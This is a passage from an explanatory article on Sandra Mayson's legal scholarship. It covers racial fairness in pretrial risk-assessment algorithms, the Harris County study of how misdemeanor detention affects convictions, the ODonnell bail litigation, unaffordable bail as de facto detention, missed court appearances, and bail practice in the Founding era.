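Other reformers would adjust the algorithm to equalize its results across racial groups, for example by requiring it to flag the same share of each group or to make errors at the same rates. Mayson objects that when the adjustment is meant to correct for biased policing, nobody usually knows how large the bias is. The adjusted forecasts therefore match neither the data nor any reality that anyone can demonstrate.

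Mayson argues that equal error rates may not ease the burden on black communities if offending rates really differ by race. She uses juvenile data in which police rearrested 140 of every 1,000 black juveniles for violence and 40 of every 1,000 white juveniles. A tool with a 10 percent false-positive rate for each group that also missed 80 percent of rearrests in each would wrongly flag 86 black juveniles and 96 white ones per 1,000. It would also miss 112 black rearrests and 32 white ones, for a total of 198 errors per 1,000 black juveniles and 128 per 1,000 white juveniles. Because most violence occurs within racial groups, the victims of the missed crimes would be disproportionately black.

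This shows that equal rates can leave unequal burdens, but Mayson does not compare these totals with those of an unadjusted tool, so they do not show whether equalizing made things worse. The sum also counts a missed rearrest and a false alarm as equally bad, which is contestable. Officials in Philadelphia decided that missing a domestic violence arrest was ten times worse than wrongly predicting one, while someone who gives great weight to the harm of jail might consider the false alarm worse. Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues provide more direct evidence on the effects of equalizing. Using the Broward County data, they estimated that equalizing false-positive rates without detaining more people would increase violent crime by 7 percent, and that 17 percent of the people detained would be low-risk.

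Mayson's deeper objection is that equalizing error rates conflicts with the purpose of measuring risk. To equalize them, a tool might have to label white defendants high risk at a 15 percent chance of rearrest and black defendants only at 25 percent. Someone with a 20 percent chance would then be labeled high risk if white but not if black. Reformers who demand equal error rates want the tool to treat people with the same eventual outcome alike, but nobody knows the outcome when the tool is used. Mayson would instead require that people with the same risk get the same score, that a score mean the same average risk for each race, and that the tool be equally good at ranking people within each race. These conditions are compatible, but they leave false-positive rates unequal.

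A black defendant in jail because of a false alarm may find this unsatisfying. Courts use the scores to decide whom to restrain, so the legal scholar Aziz Huq analyzes the tools as ways of distributing coercion. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Deborah Hellman asks whether equal accuracy or equal error rates should take priority. Mayson replies that a tool only estimates risk, and that officials are responsible for what they do about it. The economist Maximilian Kasy makes a related criticism of the whole debate in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality* (2024). He argues that most definitions of fairness reflect the interests of the decision-maker, and that researchers should study how automated decisions affect people's welfare. Mayson's preferred measures are open to that criticism if courts keep using high scores to jail people, but are easier to defend if courts change how they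 respond to those scores, as she proposes.

### Judges or algorithms

In August 2018 the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and 115 other groups declared that courts should not use risk assessment tools in pretrial decisions. Opponents of a proposed sentencing tool in Pennsylvania had made much the same case at a public hearing that June. They said that criminal records carry the effects of past discrimination, that the chance of arrest reflects where police look, and that the system should focus more on helping people succeed than on predicting failure.

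Mayson agrees with much of this criticism but thinks it applies to judges' predictions too. Judges consider the same criminal records, may have biases of their own, and often cannot explain their hunches. Researchers, however, can inspect an algorithm and measure its effects. She cites a 2016 review by Sarah Desmarais and colleagues, which found "overwhelming evidence" that structured assessments are more accurate than unstructured ones. That review covered probation and parole, not bail, and Mayson admits the evidence "is not watertight." In an experiment by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, people with no training predicted rearrest nearly as well as COMPAS.

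Courts also usually give an algorithm's score to a judge rather than replace the judge with the algorithm. Ben Green and Yiling Chen found that participants in an experiment made worse predictions than a tool even after seeing its forecasts. In Kentucky, according to Megan Stevenson, judges in largely white rural counties responded to scores differently from judges in urban counties with more black residents, and white defendants benefited more. Such findings are a reason to distrust judges, as Mayson says, but also to doubt that adding a tool will help. She accepts that combining a tool with a judge's own prediction could compound the disparities of both.

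Opponents of the tools can also reject judges' hunches and argue that the state should stop detaining people on general predictions of crime altogether. Mayson says this may be right but leaves the question outside the article. She asks only that people argue for it openly instead of imposing a fairness rule that makes prediction useless. Her later work with Stevenson strengthened the case for ending such detention by finding that hardly anyone is dangerous enough to justify jail.

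### Support before restraint

Mayson's own proposals begin with the target variable. As in *Dangerous Defendants*, she wants tools to predict serious harm instead of any arrest, but she now also requires data that measure that harm fairly. This is demanding, because even arrests for violence could misstate offending, for instance if white communities report domestic violence less often. She does not say how a court would establish that its data are good enough. But she holds that risks nobody can measure fairly "cannot justify state coercion," so doubts about the data should count against detention.

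She would also use algorithms to find the causes of disparity. If past arrests are a weaker predictor for black people than for white people, that suggests police have arrested black people too readily, and a city could change its policing. If the groups' base rates differ, she would have officials find out whether the data are inaccurate, enforcement is uneven or offending differs, and respond to the cause they find.

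Her largest proposal is that the usual response to high risk should be help, such as housing, treatment, a job or a restored driver's license. She had argued in 2015 that risk alone cannot justify punishment. If high scores led to help, a false positive would give someone assistance they did not need, and a higher false-positive rate for black defendants would do them little harm. False negatives would matter more, though. On ProPublica's figures, a program that offered help only to people with medium or high scores would miss nearly half of the white defendants who were later rearrested.

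The evidence that offering people help reduces crime is thin. Mayson's main example is a federal court program in Philadelphia for people returning from prison with a medium or high risk of violence. Judges, probation officers and volunteers help them with housing, work, therapy and old traffic fines. Over eleven years, 15 percent of participants were rearrested or had their parole revoked, against 35.8 percent of similar people outside the program. The figures come from the judges' own report, and people who enrolled may have differed from those who did not. Mayson discloses that she volunteered in the program while clerking for one of the judges. New York City's supervised release program, which offers referrals and court reminders, reported that at least 90 percent of participants in each borough avoided a felony rearrest in one quarter of 2018, but that figure has no comparison group.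 Patrick Sharkey and colleagues provide stronger evidence at the city level, estimating that ten more community nonprofits per 100,000 residents reduce violent crime by 6 percent.

Mayson acknowledges that there is "scant evidence" about what works for individuals. She replies that the evidence for electronic monitoring is also weak, and that jail prevents crime outside its walls for a time but is costly and may increase crime later. She would still allow detention of a few people who pose an acute threat. Officials might also keep the surveillance and drop the help. Mayson writes that in focused deterrence, a policing strategy meant to offer likely offenders social support along with the threat of harsher punishment, the support "tends to get lost" in practice.

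The article quickly reached people working on these problems. The Collateral Consequences Resource Center's *Algorithms, Race, and Reentry* reviewed it the year it appeared, and the Pretrial Justice Institute's *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) is a recorded interview with Mayson about the article's argument.

### Prediction outside criminal justice

Mayson extends only part of the argument to other fields. In any field, forecasts may differ between groups because the data are distorted or because the event really occurs at different rates. An employer who trains a hiring tool on past promotions, for example, may find no record of success that is free of the company's own past discrimination. But she insists that a tool reflect existing risk accurately only when its sole purpose is to measure risk. A lender, university or housing agency may have other aims, such as distributing opportunities more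 widely, and could reasonably choose a different measure of equality. She suggests that courts calculating the lost earnings of someone killed by negligence should perhaps not reproduce current pay gaps between groups.

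## Research on bail and the courts, from Houston to the Founding era

### What a week in jail does to a case

Before her survey with Stevenson on how bad people think jail is, Mayson worked on a project that measured how jail affects a criminal case. *The Downstream Consequences of Misdemeanor Pretrial Detention* (Heaton, Mayson and Stevenson, 2016) examined misdemeanor cases in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. Misdemeanors are less serious crimes that usually carry at most a year in jail. Paul Heaton, like Stevenson, is an economist by training. The *Stanford Law Review* published the article in 2017.

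Defendants in Harris County usually saw a magistrate by video within 24 hours of booking, almost always without a lawyer. Some hearings lasted less than a minute. The magistrate typically followed a bail schedule that started at $500 for a minor first offense and rose to $5,000. Heaton and colleagues counted defendants as detained if they had not posted bail within seven days of the hearing. By that measure, 53 percent of the defendants in 380,689 cases filed between 2008 and 2013 were detained. The rate was about 30 percent for people from the richest zip codes and 60 to 70 percent for people from the poorest, although the charges were about equally serious.

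Courts convicted 79 percent of the detained defendants and 56 percent of those released. The gap alone is weak evidence that detention leads to conviction, because the detained defendants also had longer criminal records and less money. The researchers therefore used regression, a statistical method, to compare defendants with similar recorded characteristics, adding more characteristics step by step.

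| Characteristics held equal (each row adds to the one above) | Remaining gap in conviction rates, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 23.6 |
| Offense (121 categories) and basic demographics | 26.6 |
| Zip code and other personal characteristics | 25.5 |
| Criminal record in the county | 22.0 |
| Whether the defendant claimed to be too poor to hire a lawyer | 15.1 |
| Bail amount | 14.0 |

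Matching people on the bail amount is useful because the court, at least in theory, considered people with the same bail equally risky. In this comparison, detention raised the chance of a guilty plea by 13 percentage points, or 25 percent, and the chance of a jail sentence by 17 points, or 43 percent. It also more than doubled the average jail sentence, adding nearly nine days.

Guilty pleas account for nearly all of the extra convictions. A person in jail on a misdemeanor charge can often go home by pleading guilty in return for a sentence of time served, while someone who fights the charge has to stay in jail. The effect on convictions was twice as large for people with no earlier charges in the county as for people with a record. It was small for drunk driving, where an alcohol test usually settles the question of guilt, and large for assault, where the evidence is often weaker. One would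 expect this pattern if some people were giving up cases they could have won, but the data do not show who was innocent.

### The day of the hearing

Two defendants with the same record, charge and bail can still differ in ways that court files don't record, such as the strength of the evidence. Heaton and colleagues therefore used the weekday of the bail hearing, which affected who got out of jail but had nothing to do with the case. Friends and relatives can more easily bring money to the jail on a weekend, and many people get paid on Friday. Of the defendants who ever posted bail, 77 percent did so within two days of the hearing, so a defendant with a Thursday hearing had a better chance of release than one with a Tuesday hearing.

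The comparison covered 146,078 cases with hearings on Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday. Average bail was $2,297 on both Tuesday and Thursday, but 40.6 percent of Tuesday's defendants were released, compared with 44.2 percent of Thursday's. If the groups were otherwise alike, any difference in their conviction rates must come from this 3.6-point difference in release rates. Dividing the difference in conviction rates by the difference in release rates gives the effect of detention on conviction. Using a version of this calculation that also controlled for the characteristics in the table, the researchers estimated the effect at 20.4 percentage points.

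An effect of that size implies that Thursday's conviction rate was only about 0.7 points lower than Tuesday's. A small hidden difference between the groups could produce such a gap. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 5 to 35 points. Heaton and colleagues treat it as a check on the regression, and it is too weak to support much more than that.

The estimated effect of detention on conviction fell from 14 percentage points to 4.2 when the researchers controlled for whether the court had appointed a lawyer. They rejected this version because having an appointed lawyer was partly a result of detention. Judges granted 90 percent of detained defendants' requests for a lawyer and only 44 percent of released defendants' requests. That is a good reason, but the result is still more sensitive to such choices than the headline figures suggest.

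The evidence on later crime is weaker. Detained defendants had fewer new misdemeanor charges than comparable released defendants for about the first 19 days, when many of them were in jail, but more by day 30. The researchers estimated that 10,000 released defendants would face about 2,800 new misdemeanor charges and 1,300 new felony charges over 18 months, and that the same people would face 3,400 and 1,700 if detained. Losing a job or a home might explain the increase, but prosecutors may also be more willing to charge someone who has a recent conviction. The day-of-the-week method was too imprecise to help much. It suggested 15 percent more felonies, with a range from 59 percent fewer to 219 percent more.

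The court data also did not reliably show who had missed court, so the study could not weigh these harms against the main purpose of bail. Later research supports the finding on convictions. The American Judges Association's *What Do We Do When We Set Bail?* (2020) reproduces the abstract of a review in which Heaton says several new studies found that detention makes conviction more likely and sentences more severe.

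In *The Scale of Misdemeanor Justice* (2018), Mayson and Stevenson estimated that prosecutors file about 13 million misdemeanor cases a year, roughly three quarters of the criminal cases in state courts. For *Misdemeanors by the Numbers* (2020), they collected court records from eight jurisdictions. These places defined and prosecuted misdemeanors so differently that Mayson and Stevenson questioned whether the category is coherent, so the Houston results may not hold elsewhere. Like Houston, though, Kentucky and Philadelphia jailed people over small sums. In 2013, more than 40 percent of misdemeanor defendants there with bail of $500 spent at least three days in jail.

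### The *ODonnell* lawsuit

In May 2016, shortly before Heaton and colleagues released their working paper, a civil rights group sued Harris County on behalf of people jailed on misdemeanor charges, in the case that became *ODonnell v. Harris County*. Chief Judge Lee Rosenthal of the federal Southern District of Texas (2017) relied on the working paper when she ruled against the county in April 2017. She called it "one of the most sophisticated and rigorous studies" of misdemeanor bail to date. The county's expert had objected that the day-of-the-week comparison ignored the specific charge and that the study overstated the effect of detention. Rosenthal rejected the criticism, noting that the researchers had controlled for the charge in both parts of their analysis.

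Rosenthal had plenty of other evidence. The plaintiffs' expert showed that in 2015 and 2016, 84 percent of people still in jail when their cases ended had pleaded guilty, compared with 49 percent of those released. The median case took 3.2 days for people who never posted bond and 120 days for those who did. Rosenthal also watched hours of video from bail hearings. In one, a magistrate repeatedly cut off a man who wanted to explain that his only criminal history was 25 years old. The study added a response to the claim that detained defendants plead guilty more often only because they have worse cases.

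According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *O'Donnell v. Harris County*, Rosenthal barred the county from detaining misdemeanor defendants who were otherwise eligible for release but could not afford bail. She also required a hearing on ability to pay within 24 hours of arrest. The Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals largely upheld her decision in February 2018 but disagreed on three points. The county settled the case in 2019.

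### Unaffordable bail as a detention order

Mayson thought the Fifth Circuit had asked too little of judges. In *Detention by Any Other Name* (2020), she criticized the court for adding the word "merely" to a quotation from its own decision in *United States v. McConnell* (1988). The addition made it seem that a federal judge who sets bail a defendant cannot pay need only explain why. But in *McConnell*, the court had reminded the defendant that the law also provides for a detention hearing.

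Her own argument starts from a contradiction in practice. Between 1990 and 2004, courts in the 75 largest urban counties refused bail outright to only 6 percent of felony defendants, but held another 32 percent on bail that they presumably could not pay. A judge usually needs a serious charge, a full hearing and strong proof to refuse bail, but has usually needed none of these to set bail higher than a defendant can pay, even though both decisions keep the defendant in jail.

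Mayson argues that the state has to justify detaining someone through unaffordable bail in the same way as detaining someone by refusing bail. It may not punish people before conviction, so it must show that holding them is necessary to prevent flight or some other harm. Both kinds of order therefore need the same safeguards against error. She does not say that unaffordable bail is always unlawful.

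Most lawsuits had instead argued that money bail discriminates against the poor. Mayson agrees, but she thinks equality alone gives judges too little guidance. Suppose a magistrate considers a defendant's poverty and still believes that only a large sum will bring him back to court. A rule against discrimination leaves unclear whether the magistrate may set that sum. If the sum counts as detention, the magistrate at least knows she must justify it as detention.

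Under Mayson's proposal, a judge would have to find out whether a defendant can pay bail without undue hardship, perhaps just by asking. If not, the judge would have to choose another condition or hold a detention hearing. Anyone still in jail because of an unpaid bond would promptly get such a hearing, as the uniform act she helped draft also provides. Mayson found no existing system that fully applied the principle. New Mexico came closest, but she objected that it left defendants to seek review themselves. She suggested that new laws might require automatic release if a court fails to hold the hearing in time.

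The proposal would take more of judges' time and end a practice many of them rely on. About twenty state constitutions guarantee bail except in extremely serious cases, and judges in those states often set bail higher than defendants they consider dangerous can pay. In *State v. Anderson* (2015), a Connecticut judge set bail at $100,000 for a psychiatric patient accused of assaults so that he would be moved to a maximum-security prison. The state's supreme court held that the man had not been denied bail. Mayson calls this reasoning "farcical." She would have judges impose conditions other than money and revoke release if a defendant breaks them, or begin civil commitment where mental illness is involved. States could also amend their constitutions to allow detention openly, as New Jersey and New Mexico have done.

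The objection Mayson takes most seriously is that unaffordable bail makes release difficult but not impossible. For example, a woman with no money may have relatives who can find $500. Mayson concedes that affordability is partly a moral judgment, because someone has to decide whether a defendant should pawn a watch, mortgage a home or miss the rent to get out. But courts already make such judgments when they decide who is too poor to hire a lawyer. She also offers a practical test, which is that bail is probably unaffordable if money alone keeps someone in jail 48 hours after the first chance to pay.

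The Houston data suggest that this test would include some people who can pay. Nearly a quarter of the defendants who posted bail took more than two days to do it. Others may choose not to post it because they expect to plead guilty and want credit for the time served. The courts would have to hold some unnecessary hearings as a result, but that seems a modest burden if the alternative is to leave people in jail without a hearing.

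A hearing does not guarantee release, though. Federal law already bars judges from imposing a financial condition that results in detention, and it requires a hearing before they order someone held. Yet the federal detention rate exceeds 70 percent, and was 53 percent in 2017 even when undocumented residents are excluded. Mayson calls the federal system a "cautionary tale" and says her proposal achieves nothing unless the standards for detention are strict.

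Local courts may also be slow to follow new rules. After Georgia changed its misdemeanor bail law, Mayson, Lauren Sudeall, Andrea Woods, Anthony Potts and Guthrie Armstrong observed hearings and interviewed officials for *Boots and Bail on the Ground* (2020). They found that a few counties had made good progress but most still needed to make more.

### Who misses court

Judges commonly justify money bail as a way to make defendants come back to court. *Systemic Failure to Appear in Court* (2023) examines who besides defendants fails to appear. Mayson wrote the article with Stevenson and two Penn researchers, the criminologist Aurélie Ouss and the doctoral student Lindsay Graef. She also summarized the research in a short policy paper, "Court No-Shows: A Systemic Issue," according to the Association of American Law Schools.

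The four researchers used court records from Philadelphia for 2010 to 2020. Defendants missed at least one hearing in 19 percent of cases, while an essential witness or a lawyer missed at least one in 53 percent. Police officers, the most common witnesses, failed to appear in 31 percent of their cases.

The 53 percent figure combines several people, and someone is more likely to be absent when a case needs more people, so it does not show that a typical witness is less reliable than a typical defendant. The police figure is a fairer comparison, and it is still well above the defendants' rate. Officers come to court as part of their job, so their absences are unlikely to be flight from justice. Conflicting shifts and poor notice are more likely causes, and defendants can have similar problems.

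These findings weaken the case for treating a missed date as evidence that a defendant needs to be jailed or threatened with a financial loss. Courts might do more good by sending reminders and scheduling hearings around the people who have to attend. But the findings do not show that money bail fails to bring defendants back, because the research compares groups of people, not methods of release. Better attendance also would not always help defendants, since a prosecutor may have to drop the case if an essential witness stays away.

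### Bail in the early republic

Disputes over money bail are also about history, because judges often look to early practice when they interpret the Constitution. The Eighth Amendment forbids "excessive bail," and many state constitutions say that defendants are "bailable by sufficient sureties." A surety is someone who promises to answer for the defendant's return. "Bail at the Founding" (*Harvard Law Review*, 2024), which Mayson wrote with Kellen Funk, a legal historian at Columbia Law School, explores what these constitutional provisions meant. The two had already worked together on an amicus brief in *In re Humphrey*, a California case about unaffordable bail. The American Law Institute reports that in 2025 the article won the William Nelson Cromwell Foundation's prize for the legal history article of the year.

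Funk and Mayson focused on the years from about 1790 to 1810. They read statutes, court decisions, legal treatises and manuals for justices of the peace. They also used surviving court and jail records to see whether practice matched the law.

Bail at that time was a pledge. For bail of $500, the defendant and the sureties formally acknowledged that they would owe $500 if the defendant failed to appear. They did not have to pay anything beforehand, and they owed nothing if the defendant came to court. Today, a defendant with $500 bail may have to deposit the full amount before leaving jail or pay a bail bondsman a nonrefundable fee, usually about 10 percent.

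The history makes it harder to defend cash bail as a Founding-era tradition and fits Mayson's argument about unaffordable bail. Anthony Highmore, who wrote the leading English treatise on bail in 1783, warned judges against demanding so much security that it "amounts to a denial of bail." The American colonies gave defendants a broader right to bail than English law did, usually with an exception only for capital crimes. Congress adopted a similar rule for federal cases in 1789.

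None of this proves that the Constitution forbids cash bail, since early courts may have gone without it but never decided that it was unlawful. The system of personal pledges also favored defendants who knew people with property. A stranger or a poor laborer who could not find an acceptable surety might stay in jail. A Connecticut law of 1672, which Mayson discussed in her 2020 article, protected people from jail before judgment only if they could offer "sufficient security," which supports the view that the right to bail was conditional. Mayson acknowledged that reading but noted that other historical evidence suggests a right to actual release.

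### Current research

Mayson's current article on the constitutional standards for pretrial detention addresses what the state must prove before it may detain anyone. She left this question open in 2020, and courts still have to answer it if unaffordable bail is detention.

Her 2020 article described two opposing views of when the state may detain someone before trial. Bail companies and some of the Harris County judges argued in litigation that probable cause to believe someone committed a crime is enough to hold that person until trial, which leaves release to the state's discretion. The other view treats freedom before trial as a fundamental right, so the state must prove that detention is necessary by clear and convincing evidence, at a hearing where the defendant can answer.

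Mayson favors the second view. She points out that if probable cause were enough, *Salerno* would have been an easy case, and the Supreme Court would not have needed to examine the federal statute's safeguards so closely. But the Court did not expressly reject the other view, and courts that require proof of necessity have also disagreed about how strong it must be. Some have required clear and convincing evidence, while others have accepted a preponderance, meaning that detention is more likely than not to be necessary, and have not required judges to put their reasons in writing.
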